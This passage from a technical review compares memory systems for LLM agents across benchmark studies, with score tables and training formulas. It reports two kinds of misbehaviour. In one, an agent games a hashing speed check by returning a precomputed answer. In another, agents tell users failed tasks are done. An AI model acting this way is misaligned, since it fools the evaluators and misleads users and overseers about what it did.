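This is hard to reconcile with the result that hard tasks should come first. One possible explanation is that the solution to a long household task can be reused because it contains the steps of many shorter ones, whereas a hard web task early in the stream is more likely to produce a bad lesson. Ye and colleagues found many such lessons. The agent could only use a browser, but its memory repeatedly included advice to use programming interfaces it couldn't call. Giving the memory-writing model more information about the environment and the scoring recovered 31% of the loss.

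Memory also made the results less predictable, widening the spread between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Early luck affects what the agent stores, which then affects every later task. For example, if the refund agent's first rejected call has an unusual cause, the agent may follow the wrong lesson for the rest of the week.

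### AgentStream: five memories and three kinds of stream

Yan and colleagues had their agents learn without access to the correct answers. The agents used only what happened during a task, such as error messages, and their own judgment of how it went. Most deployed agents have to learn this way.

They took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks: AppWorld, SWE-bench Verified, the multi-turn part of BFCL, the telecom part of tau2-Bench, BrowseComp-Plus (research questions that draw on a fixed set of documents) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions).

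Yan and colleagues tested the agent on three kinds of task stream, each with three random orderings. In the isolated stream, the agent had a separate memory for each benchmark. In the sequential stream, it worked through the benchmarks one after another with a single memory. In the interleaved stream, it also had a single memory, but the 300 tasks arrived in mixed order.

They compared five memory systems. ACE puts its whole playbook into the context, while A-Mem retrieves linked notes and ReasoningBank retrieves lessons. AutoSkill writes reusable skills and retrieves the relevant ones. Harness, which they built, revises the agent's instructions, skills and notes together. The table gives average scores in percent. Each model has a single score without memory, because nothing carries over between tasks.

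| Model and stream | No memory | ACE | A-Mem | ReasoningBank | AutoSkill | Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, isolated | 45.8 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 44.2 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.4, sequential | 45.8 | 44.5 | 48.3 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4, interleaved | 45.8 | 42.4 | 50.4 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, isolated | 56.6 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sequential | 56.6 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 56.4 |
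| Gemini 3.1 Pro, interleaved | 56.6 | 58.3 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 59.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, isolated | 63.9 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, sequential | 63.9 | 66.6 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, interleaved | 63.9 | 61.9 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.8 |

Memory raised the average in 14 of the 15 combinations of memory and stream with Gemini and 13 with Claude, but in only 4 with GPT-5.4. A-Mem was the best memory for GPT-5.4 but the worst for Gemini when averaged over the three streams. With Claude, the five memories' averages were within one point of each other.

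Costs varied more than scores. In a single run per stream, A-Mem made GPT-5.4 almost six times as expensive per task on average. ReasoningBank cut Gemini's cost by about a third, partly because the agent needed fewer steps.

### How much of the ranking is noise

GPT-5.4's highest score is 50.4, with A-Mem in the interleaved stream, which is 4.6 points higher than without memory. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 50 telecom tasks, where the average rose from 50% to 76%. On the other five benchmarks, the agent averaged 45.3 with A-Mem and 44.9 without memory.

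The telecom scores also varied widely between runs. A-Mem solved 82%, 94% and 52% of these tasks in the three interleaved runs, and 12%, 54% and 84% in the three isolated runs. As a result, its best stream overall was the sequential one in the first run, the interleaved one in the second and the isolated one in the third. That 50.4 is therefore not a sound basis for choosing a memory for a mixed stream.

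The gains for the other two models, Gemini and Claude, have a different weakness. Yan and colleagues report a single score for each no-memory baseline, with no measure of spread, and compare all 15 combinations with these scores. By a calculation from their averages, almost three-quarters of Gemini's mean gain comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where the baseline was 34%, and about nine-tenths of Claude's comes from the telecom tasks. If a model's baseline scored low by chance on that benchmark, most of the model's apparent gain would disappear for all five memories. This is quite possible, since the no-memory agent that Ye and colleagues tested varied by 6.7 points between runs on a set of 45 tasks.

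Yan and colleagues conclude that memory helps only models above a certain level of ability, because a weak model fills its memory with failures. This is plausible, but GPT-5.4 is a poor example of a weak model. Its average is low largely because it scored 2% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini scored 52% and Claude 38%. That score looks more like a fault in the set-up than a lack of knowledge. Without this benchmark, GPT-5.4 averages 54.5 and Gemini 57.6, which is a small gap to explain such different results.

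The evidence that interleaving tasks hurts ACE is firmer, because it comes from comparing two streams and doesn't depend on the baseline. With both GPT-5.4 and Claude, ACE's worst isolated run beat its best interleaved run, though with Gemini the runs overlapped. Interleaving probably hurts because ACE shows the agent everything it has learned, whatever the task. By the end of the interleaved stream, Claude's playbook had 1,251 entries, so an agent trying to fix a customer's phone also had to read advice on patching software and searching documents.

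### When later tasks depend on earlier ones

An agent could solve nearly every task in these two benchmarks without seeing the others. Earlier tasks may teach it a useful habit, but they don't contain anything like the $60 refund that a later task requires. The benchmarks therefore mostly test whether an agent gets better at a kind of work.

*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses streams of tasks in which later tasks need facts, decisions or files from earlier ones. It compares agents that start afresh, agents that keep their earlier state but can't update it, and agents that keep and update it. This comparison separates recovering from a failure by trying again, changing what the memory contains, and doing better on a later task because of that change, all of which a single score mixes together.

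The study tested five agent frameworks on 19,635 task slots. Retrying fixed only a limited share of failed tasks, and changes to memory often did not improve later performance. No framework was best at both retaining knowledge and developing skills. The number of lessons a shop's agent has written may therefore have little to do with how many refunds it handles correctly.

### Separate pools for failures and successes

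Agents may learn different things from failures and successes. To test this, *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) keeps lessons from each in a separate pool. After every 20 tasks, a model reads the trajectories without the correct answers and drafts up to two lessons of each kind per task. It looks for successes and failures within a task, so a failed refund can still yield a lesson from the steps that went well. The model then merges the drafts into the two pools, which hold at most ten lessons each. The agent is given every lesson from both pools at every task.

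The agent, GPT-5.5, handled requests that each needed several tools, which it had to find by searching. The test used four streams of 200 tasks, and the scores exclude the first 20 tasks of each stream because the memory was still empty. "Tools found" is the share of the needed tools that the agent's searches returned, and "correct calls" is the share of its relevant calls that were right.

| Lessons available | Tools found | Correct calls | Turns per task | Correct answers |
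| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

The agent searched more widely when it had lessons from failures and worked more efficiently when it had lessons from successes. Both differences were statistically significant. In one task, a user preparing a class presentation wanted a fact about the number 42, links to learning resources on diversity, and an example of the word "excellent" in use. Without memory, the agent made one vague search, found only a dictionary and invented the links. With both kinds of lessons, it searched for each item separately and found tools for all three.

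All three memories improved the answers, but the differences between them in the last column could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that the pools need to be separate, because no version put both kinds of lesson into one pool. The agent with both pools could also see twice as many lessons as the agents with one pool.

Lessons from one stream also helped on another with mostly different subjects. In a smaller test, the agent answered 72.0% of questions correctly without memory, 75.0% with another user's lessons, and 78.5% when it kept updating those lessons. Building a memory from scratch gave 78.0%, so the borrowed lessons added little once the agent had its own. They would be most useful during its first tasks.

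### When experience keeps an agent on a poor route

A long task can resemble a stream of tasks, because the agent makes many attempts and learns from each. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 AI research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program or fine-tuning a model, with 2 to 12 hours for each. An automatic check scored every solution from 0 to 1.

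One experiment measured the value of experience within a task by stopping each run near its midpoint and continuing it in two ways. The first agent kept everything it had learned. The second started with the same half-finished solution but without the earlier context, notes or code comments. The experiment compared each agent's next submission, before the second agent had time to rediscover much.

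Experience raised the average score for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. In the sorting task, GPT-5.5 had learned that one method was slow, but it immediately returned to that method when it no longer had this knowledge.

But experience sometimes led an agent to stick with a worse method. In a cryptography task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried a stronger algorithm once, found it slow and given it up. The agent that remembered this kept using a weaker method, while the agent without the memory tried the stronger algorithm again, implemented it properly and got a better result. The first agent had wrongly generalized from one slow attempt to the algorithm itself. A refund agent could make the same mistake if it concluded from one outage that the payment service never works at night.

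Li and colleagues also had each model write down lessons from one solved task and use them on others of the same broad kind, 19 in all. The average score rose by 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.063 for GPT-5.5, hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7, and fell by 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.021 for LongCat-2.0. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking constraints and restoring the last working version. It scored zero in 13 of 57 runs without the lessons and in none with them. Claude, by contrast, spent six rounds on one task applying a trick for reusing stored results, although the inputs almost never repeated.

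Gemini's best score on a task to speed up a hashing program rose by 0.62, but the program hashed no faster. Gemini had learned from an earlier task to imitate the expected output, and here it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the saved copy during the timed test. A gain can therefore mean that an agent has learned to satisfy the check, which is a particular risk when the agent learns from the same check that scores it.

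### Matching a memory to a stream

The choice of memory depends first on whether later tasks need facts from earlier ones. For example, a shop whose customers refer back to agreed refunds needs stored records, even if another type of memory does well in AgentStream.

If the tasks mostly repeat and someone reliably marks whether each attempt succeeded, the results from Evo-Memory support starting with a plain store of successful cases. Such a store is simple to build, and a more elaborate memory should replace it only if it performs better. If nobody marks the outcomes, the agent has to judge for itself which attempts succeeded, and the argument for the store is weaker.

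A stream that mixes different kinds of tasks is a problem for any memory that shows the agent everything. If the same agent handles refunds and maintains the shop's website, the simplest remedy is to give it a separate playbook for each job, which turns one interleaved stream into two isolated ones. The alternative is to retrieve only what seems relevant. In AgentStream, agents with the three retrieval-based memories scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher on average in the interleaved stream than in the isolated one, a difference well within the noise.

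Agents don't always improve, even when a stream contains only one kind of work. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* cites results from EvoMemBench, a test with separate streams of 50 tasks in four domains. ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate in three domains but cut it from 54% to 14% in the fourth, a set of stock-trading tasks. ReasoningBank, which did not help GPT-5.4 in AgentStream, raised the overall average on EvoMemBench from 45.0% to 68.5%.

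The choice also has to suit the model, so it may need to change when the model does. GLM-5.2 gained 0.040 with its own lessons but lost 0.012 when Li and colleagues gave it lessons written by LongCat. LongCat also did worse with GLM's lessons than with its own, even though GLM is the stronger model. A team that switches its agent to a new model should therefore test the old lessons before keeping them, and may do better to let the new model write its own from the stored trajectories.

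For long, exploratory work, the cryptography example suggests occasionally running a second agent without the notes and comparing the results. This takes extra compute, but it is one of the few ways to discover that an approach was wrongly recorded as a dead end.

Any such choice needs testing on the shop's own tasks, with several runs in different orders, both with and without memory. It is easy to skip repeating the no-memory runs because nothing in them changes, but an error in that baseline shifts the measured gain of every memory compared with it.

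## One experiment with all three types: recall against planning

In April 2026, Qiao and colleagues tested all three types of memory on the same questions, using the same small model to search. Their scores mostly suggest that planning matters more than recalling past tool interactions, although their discussion of the results can leave the opposite impression.

The system they built, Memory Intelligence Agent (MIA), answers questions that require web searches, many of them about a picture.

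### A manager, a planner and an executor

MIA splits the work between three models. The executor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, does the searching in the usual agent loop. It is a small model that can read images, and it has a text search and an image search that it can use only once per question.

The planner, Qwen3-8B, has no tools. It reads the question and a few records of successful and failed past searches, then writes a step-by-step plan of at most 300 words. Once the executor has an answer, the planner reads the trajectory and either accepts the answer or writes a second plan. It can replan only once per question.

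The manager, Qwen3-32B, maintains the records. It reduces each image to a short caption and each trajectory to a numbered summary. Its instructions include an example summary for a question about a place in a photograph. In that example, an image search suggested the Palace of the Lost City, a text search pointed to South Africa, and a more specific search confirmed it. A new record replaces an old one that it closely resembles.

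MIA ranks records by more than similarity:

$$\text{score} = 0.7\,\text{sim} + 0.3\,\frac{s}{u+1} + 0.3\,\frac{1}{u+1}$$

*sim* measures how well the question and any caption match the record, scaled so that the best match scores 1 and the worst 0. *u* is how often MIA has used the record, and *s* is how many of those uses ended in success. The last two terms add up to 0.3(*s* + 1)/(*u* + 1). A record therefore gets the full 0.3 if MIA has never used it or if every use ended in success, and 0.15 if four of nine uses did. A record's age does not affect its score.

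MIA combines the three types. The manager's store is retrieval memory, the plan is guidance written new for each question, and the changes to the planner's weights while the system is in use are test-time learning. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) describes a web agent with a similar division of work. Its memory manager and acting model also stay fixed, and training changes only the planner.

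### How the planner's weights change

For each question, MIA goes through these steps:

1. The planner writes four plans.
2. A router, which is the manager's model with different instructions, picks one plan. It sees pairs of good and bad plans from earlier questions as examples. The executor follows the chosen plan, and the resulting answer is the one that counts.
3. The executor also tries the other three plans.
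4. A judging model compares all four answers with the correct one.
5. The manager stores the shortest successful search and one failed search, chosen at random.
6. A training program updates the planner, one batch of questions at a time.

The planner's reward for each plan is:

$$R = 0.7\,c_2 + 0.2\,c_1 + 0.05\,d + 0.05\,f$$

*c*₁ is 1 if the executor's first answer was correct, and *c*₂ is 1 if its final answer was. If the planner made no second plan, the two answers are the same. *d* is 1 if the planner kept a correct first answer or replanned after a wrong one. *f* is 1 if the output had the required format.

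The update uses GRPO, the method that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested, but it also divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the four plans turn out as follows, all in the right format.

| What happened | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first answer was right | 1.0 | 1.22 |
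| The first answer was wrong, and a second plan led to the right one | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| The first answer was wrong, and so was the answer after a second plan | 0.1 | −0.93 |
| The answer was wrong, and the planner accepted it | 0.05 | −1.04 |

The mean reward μ is 0.4875 and the standard deviation is about 0.419, so the first advantage is (1.0 − 0.4875)/0.419 = 1.22. Training then changes the weights to increase this quantity:

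$$J = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

ρ is the new probability of a word divided by its old probability, and *n* counts the words that the planner wrote, leaving out everything from the executor and its tools. The clipping keeps each step small. If ε were 0.2, for example, training would gain nothing by making a word in a good plan more than 20% likelier.

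Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large advantage. Suppose all four answers are wrong, and the planner replans in three cases but accepts the fourth answer. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, so the advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. The last is the largest in magnitude in either example, even though none of the plans worked. This trains the planner to replan after a wrong answer, which is reasonable but didn't help here.

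### Scores on eleven sets of questions

Qiao and colleagues used seven sets of questions with images (8,168 questions) and four text-only sets (24,411 questions). Of the text-only sets, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA have questions that require combining several documents. The fourth consists of 103 harder questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants.

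They compared MIA with a no-memory baseline, five systems of the kinds described earlier, and *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system that also pairs a planner with an executor. Memento's planner has a "case bank" of past tasks, each with its plan and outcome, but its weights don't change.

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with each set counting equally. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) is plain retrieval of similar records.

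| System | Type | Seven image sets | Four text-only sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | — | 44.7 | 41.2 |
| RAG | Retrieval | 43.0 | 39.2 |
| Mem0 | Retrieval | 37.7 | 39.6 |
| A-Mem | Retrieval | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| ReasoningBank | Guidance | 46.3 | 42.7 |
| ExpeL | Guidance | 47.0 | 45.6 |
| Memento | Past cases given to a planner | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| MIA | All three | 53.6 | 53.5 |

MIA beat every other system in the table on all eleven sets. Its lead over Memento ranged from 1.2 points on MMSearch, a set of 171 questions, to 9.1 points on one of the researchers' own image sets.

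All three retrieval systems averaged below the agent without memory on both kinds of question. The largest drop was on FVQA-test, a set of factual questions about images, where the executor scored 61.4% without memory and 38.5% with A-Mem. Qiao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to irrelevant material in long memories. A model with only 7 billion parameters is probably also worse than most at ignoring such material.

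Most of MIA's reported gain comes from training the model to search rather than from memory. The abstract gives an average improvement of 31 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. A calculation from the published scores puts that model's average on the image sets at 22.5% before any training, when it already had the search tools. Training it to search raised the average to 44.7% without memory, which accounts for 22 of the 31 points. The planner, the memory and test-time learning account for the other nine.

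### Why the agent without memory made few tool calls

Qiao and colleagues also plotted how many tools each agent called on a sample of tasks, and concluded, among other things, that memory is essential. They write that the agent without memory used tools very little and had the poorest accuracy, which they attribute to its inability to recall earlier tool interactions over several turns of reasoning.

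The paper's own tables contradict the part about accuracy. On the image sets, the agent without memory averaged 1.7 points more than RAG and 12.3 more than A-Mem. Qiao and colleagues also note elsewhere in the paper that retrieval systems generally did worse than no memory. The agent without memory came last only on GAIA. It answered 12 of the 103 questions correctly there, compared with 13 for A-Mem, 15 for RAG and 17 for Mem0, but differences of one to five questions are weak evidence.

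The explanation also fails to distinguish recall within a task from recall across tasks. The agent "without memory" could read its earlier searches on the current question in its context. The memory systems supplied only records of other questions, so they would not have reminded the agent of those searches.

A low number of tool calls doesn't look like forgetting either, because an agent that couldn't remember its searches would more likely repeat them and make more calls. It suggests that the agent stopped early, which was also the most common error when Hwang and colleagues gave agents correct tool suggestions. The executor's training may have encouraged this. Its reward was 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.2 for making a successful tool call and 0.1 for the right format, so one call earned the whole tool bonus. An agent with a plan had a list of searches to work through, while the agent without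 memory had to decide for itself when to continue. Telling that agent to search at least three times before answering would have been a simple way to test this explanation.

### Planning with and without a history

Qiao and colleagues also conclude that planning for the current question works better than relying on past experience alone. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that recall matters more than planning, and it is better supported. They built MIA up one part at a time and tested each version.

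| Version | Seven image sets | Four text-only sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executor alone | 44.7 | 41.2 |
| Executor reads past records | 45.1 | 40.5 |
| Executor follows a plan, with no memory | 47.2 | 44.6 |
| Planner reads past records | 48.2 | 45.3 |
| The same, with a possible second plan | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| The same, with a smaller but trained planner | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| The same, with learning in use (full MIA) | 53.6 | 53.5 |

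According to the paper's text, memory alone lowers the image average by 0.4 points, which would make it 44.3. But the scores for the individual sets average 45.1, a rise of 0.4 points, and the table uses 45.1.

The first four rows show the effects of planning and memory, separately and together. Planning alone raised the two averages by 2.6 and 3.4 points. Memory alone raised one by 0.4 and lowered the other by 0.7. Without memory, the planning agent scored slightly higher than ReasoningBank and ExpeL on the image sets, but a point lower than ExpeL on the text-only sets.

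Adding past records to the planner raised its average by only 0.9 points on the seven image sets and 0.7 on the text-only sets. Sampling error alone gives the image average a standard error of roughly 0.8, so the 0.9-point gain could easily be due to chance. The planner's access to past records accounts for about a tenth of the full gain on the image sets, from 44.7 to 53.6, and for a smaller share on the text-only sets. These shares depend somewhat on the order in which the parts were added, and the records may help more when the planner has learned to use them.

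Past records still seem to have helped the planner more than the executor (0.9 versus 0.4, and 0.7 versus −0.7). But on the image sets, this depends on counting each set equally. If every question counts equally, the records add about 1.5 points when the executor reads them and 1.4 when the planner does. The change comes mainly from LiveVQA, the largest image set, where the executor did better with the records themselves (37.8%) than with a plan based on them (36.0%). The evidence for the planner's advantage is strongest on the text-only sets, where the advantage remains under either method.

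The plans in these versions came from Qwen3-32B, a model more than four times the size of the executor, so part of the gain from planning comes from a bigger model's help. The same problem arose when a strong model sent reminders to a weaker one. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because the trained planner, with 8 billion parameters, did better than the untrained one with 32 billion.

Qiao and colleagues didn't test planning and memory separately with stronger executors. With test-time learning switched off, MIA raised GPT-5.4's scores by 8.9 points on LiveVQA and 6.4 on HotpotQA. The gains were 3.1 and 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 1.8 and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the pattern holds, the best executors of late 2026 would gain little from a small separate planner.

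### Memento's own tests

Memento provides a second estimate of how much planning and past cases each contribute. Its planner is GPT-4.1 and its executor is usually o4-mini, so the models are much stronger than MIA's. The planner breaks a task into subtasks, the executor works on them with its tools, and the planner revises the plan until the task is done. The system then adds the task, the final plan and the outcome to the case bank.

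Memento can choose cases in two ways. One is an ordinary similarity search. The other trains a small network *Q* to predict the probability that a case *c* will be a good reference for a task *s*. After each task, with *r* = 1 for success and 0 for failure, training reduces this loss:

$$L = -r\log Q(s,c) - (1-r)\log\big(1 - Q(s,c)\big)$$

If the network gave a case a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the task succeeds and 1.61 when it fails, so confident mistakes change the network most. The network is a form of test-time learning, like the OMCE controller.

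Zhou and colleagues scored answers in two ways. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference and penalizes extra ones. The judged score is the share of answers that a judging model accepts. The table lists F1 first, then the judged score.

| Set-up | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | Seven web-research sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executor with tools | 11.2 / 15.8 | 48.5 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 60.7 |
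| With a planner | 22.2 / 17.4 | 81.0 / 89.7 | 59.9 / 72.2 |
| With a planner and past cases | 26.7 / 24.4 | 84.7 / 95.0 | 66.6 / 80.4 |

By F1, planning helps far more than past cases. On the web-research sets, for example, planning adds 29.1 points and cases add 6.7. By judged score, cases add more than planning in the first two columns (7.0 points against 1.6, and 5.3 against 4.9) and less in the third (8.2 against 11.5). On SimpleQA, 84.8% of the executor's answers were accepted even without a planner, but its F1 was only 48.5, so many of its correct answers were probably too wordy to score well on F1. Much of the planner's F1 gain may therefore come from shorter answers.

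The cases look less valuable in Zhou and colleagues' repeated tests, which ran the web-research questions five times. The version with similarity search rose from 79.8% to 84.9%, and the version with the trained network from 80.5% to 85.4%. But the version with no case memory also rose, from 78.7% to 84.5%, and was never more than two points behind. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why an agent that stores no cases should improve. A question may have counted as solved once the agent had solved it in any round, in which case the rise comes from retrying. A gap of one or two points is still hard to reconcile with the 8.2 points that cases added in the other test on the same questions.

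Using more than a few cases did not improve the results further. The judged score on these questions was 72.2% with no cases, 77.9% with one, 78.5% with four and 78.1% with 32. Past cases also helped on new kinds of question. When the bank contained cases from four of the seven sets, the scores on the other three rose by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

The choice of planner mattered about as much, so a comparison of recall with planning depends on which model writes the plans. On GAIA, with o3 as the executor, the system solved 70.9% of the tasks when GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and 63.0% when o3 did, although o3 is the stronger reasoner. In the traces, o3 often answered the question itself instead of planning, or wrote plans so long that they misled the executor.

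### What else differed between the systems

Qiao and colleagues tried to make their comparison fair by training three versions of the executor to search: one with no extra text in its prompt, one with past records, and one with a guide or plan. Each system used the matching version, so no executor was tested on a kind of prompt it hadn't been trained on. But this meant that the no-memory agent, the retrieval systems and the planning systems used three different sets of weights. Training the executor added 22 points, so a small difference in how well the three versions learned could account for gaps of two or three points between systems. A fairer test might run all three versions without memory to see whether they perform equally well.

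In the instructions that Qiao and colleagues published with their code, Qwen3-32B also supplies the plans during this training. When the executor answered incorrectly, it received a revised plan and tried again. The planning systems therefore used an executor that had practised with a larger model's help, while the no-memory agent presumably used one that had not.

The full version of MIA received the correct answer to each question only after it had responded. These answers determined which records the manager marked as successes and which plans the training rewarded. Qiao and colleagues call the other systems "supervised baselines", which suggests that they received the answers too, so access to the answers probably doesn't explain MIA's lead. But it makes the scores a poor guide to live work, where agents rarely receive correct answers.

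MIA also had more attempts. During learning it tried four plans for each question, each with a possible second plan. How much this helped its score depends on when the router chose a plan, which the paper describes in two ways. In the step-by-step algorithm, the router picks a plan before the executor tries any of them. In the main text, it picks from the plans and their finished trajectories, which would be closer to giving the agent four tries and submitting the best. The last row of the build-up table adds the four plans, the router and the weight updates together, so its gains of 2.6 and 3.2 points can't be credited to the weight updates alone. The paper lacks a control that writes four plans and uses the router but never changes its weights.

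Some of what the planner learned was also specific to each set of questions. Its outputs became shorter as it worked through 2WikiMultiHopQA and longer on LiveVQA. This specialization helps an agent that does one kind of work. It might help less when the tasks are mixed, which the paper doesn't test.

Finally, a model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference. The same model also managed MIA's records, chose its plans and supplied its rewards. Every system had the same judge, so ordinary errors should affect them all about equally. But only MIA trained its planner on this judge's verdicts during the test, which could have taught MIA to produce answers that the judge accepts. The risk seems small, because the answers are short and factual and the planner doesn't write them.

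### Learning without the correct answers

Qiao and colleagues also ran MIA without giving it the correct answers during the test. Three copies of Qwen3-32B, each with its own instructions, review every trajectory. One checks the reasoning, another checks whether the sources support the claims, and the third checks whether the agent gave a real answer. A fourth copy reads the reviews and decides whether the answer is right. That verdict replaces the correct answer in the records and the rewards.

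This version averaged 50.6% on the image sets and 52.5% on the text-only sets, compared with 53.6% and 53.5% for full MIA. It still beat Memento's averages by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Its planner was the original Qwen3-8B rather than the one trained in advance, so the gap between the two versions of MIA reflects the loss of both the correct answers and that training. The executor was the usual one, which had learned from correct answers before the test.

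On four of the sets, they added the parts one at a time.

| Version, without correct answers | FVQA-test | LiveVQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executor alone | 61.4 | 33.0 | 61.2 | 51.0 |
| Plan and possible second plan, no memory | 59.6 | 36.5 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
| The same, with past records | 57.6 | 28.5 | 66.9 | 56.4 |
| The same, with learning in use | 65.1 | 40.1 | 71.6 | 61.7 |

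Past records helped on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but they lowered the LiveVQA score by eight points, to well below what the executor scored alone. One likely cause is wrong verdicts, which would have led the manager to store failed searches as examples to follow. The untrained planner may also have been bad at using records of any quality.

Learning in use then raised all four scores by 4.7 to 11.6 points. This step again includes the four plans and the router. Mirtaheri and colleagues, by contrast, found that putting past successes in the context helped more than updating the weights. Their agent stored only attempts that had passed a reliable check, which may be why its records were more useful.

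Repeating the same questions raised the average over these four sets from 59.6% to 61.1% on the second pass and 61.7% on the third. These gains don't show that the agent would do better on new questions.

### How far the finding about planners goes

On ten of the eleven sets, a planner that reads past records and passes on a plan did better than an executor that reads the records itself. The objections weaken this result the least, though much of the advantage comes from having any plan. *MemPlan* (2026) reports a similar result with a very different method. Its agent plays text adventures using a formal planning program, and past successes lead the program to favor some assumptions while past failures rule others out. This agent scored higher than agents that read their memories as text, but the comparison covered only seven games.

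The ranking of the memory systems is less likely to hold elsewhere. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, A-Mem improved GPT-5.4's performance over its no-memory baseline and ReasoningBank reduced it, the reverse of the order here. *MemComposer* (2026) reports that on tau2-Bench, the customer-service test, Memento was the strongest rival system with one small model but fell behind with another.

MIA's questions also don't depend on one another. The agent can look up every answer on the web, so past records can help only by improving its searches. The experiment doesn't show how recall compares with planning when a task needs information found only in an earlier task, as the $60 refund does.

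MIA's planner would be badly suited to that refund because its instructions forbid it to include any factual information in a plan, presumably to stop it from guessing the answer. If the manager retrieved a record of last week's agreement, the planner could tell the executor to find the agreed amount, run the policy check and then pay, but it couldn't pass on the amount itself. A shop using this design would have to let the executor see the stored fact as well as the plan.

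## When tools change and past experience misleads

Suppose the company behind the shop's refund tool changes it to read amounts in cents instead of dollars. The agent correctly remembers that it agreed to refund a customer $60, and that it entered 50 last week to refund another customer $50. So it enters 60, the tool accepts the call, and the customer gets 60 cents and a message that the $60 refund has gone through.

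The agent has followed an outdated procedure. Its record accurately describes how the tool worked last week and hasn't lost any conditions through rewriting. An outdated fact, such as a $60 offer that a colleague has since raised to $75, is easier to catch. In MERIT, the changed facts came up in later conversations, so a store could hold both values, and dates could show which was newer. When a tool changes, often nobody tells the agent, so its store contains only the old procedure.

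Du calls this problem schema drift and warns that invalid records will build up in a memory that doesn't account for it. An error message would at least alert the agent, as it did on Monday, but many services don't send one. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of commercial services in which four out of five ignored a field they didn't recognize and reported no error. It also notes that in Todoist, a to-do list app, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

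### Why agents repeat earlier calls

Agents tend to copy what they did in similar cases. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents: one that queried hospital records, one that planned driving routes and one that classified network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled the one in the retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembled the recorded output, a pattern they call experience-following.

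Past records help largely because the agent copies them, but copying also spreads mistakes. The hospital agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed set of 100 records. Its score fell to 13.0% when it stored every new attempt and rose to 38.9% when it stored only the correct ones. The tools in these tests never changed, so records that were correct when stored stayed correct.

### How the experiment worked

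Xu and colleagues kept the agent's past experience accurate but changed the tools. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. One version might call a field "attendees" and the other "guests", or one might number weekdays from Monday and the other from Sunday. If an agent used the wrong version's form, the service accepted the call and returned its usual response, but ignored the unknown field or misread the number. The agent could always search the current documentation or look up what the service had saved.

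Agents in two groups first completed a task themselves, then received a similar one. Between tasks, the service stayed the same for one group (valid experience) and switched to the other version for the second (outdated experience). A third group did only the final task. Each change was tested in both directions so that neither experienced group faced a harder version overall. Xu and colleagues ran 12,624 episodes across six models and excluded 136, mostly because the agent never completed the first task.

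The table shows the percentage of final tasks that agents completed correctly. With incomplete documentation, agents could find the range of a value, such as 1 to 4, but not its meaning.

| What the agent could look up | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete documentation | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Complete: new field or value, in the documentation only | 100 | 100 | 26 |
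| Complete: new field or value, also in the tool's definition | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Complete: new meaning of a number | 88 | 100 | 42 |

When the agents with outdated experience failed a task, they nearly always told the user it was done. They did so in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation.

### An event without guests

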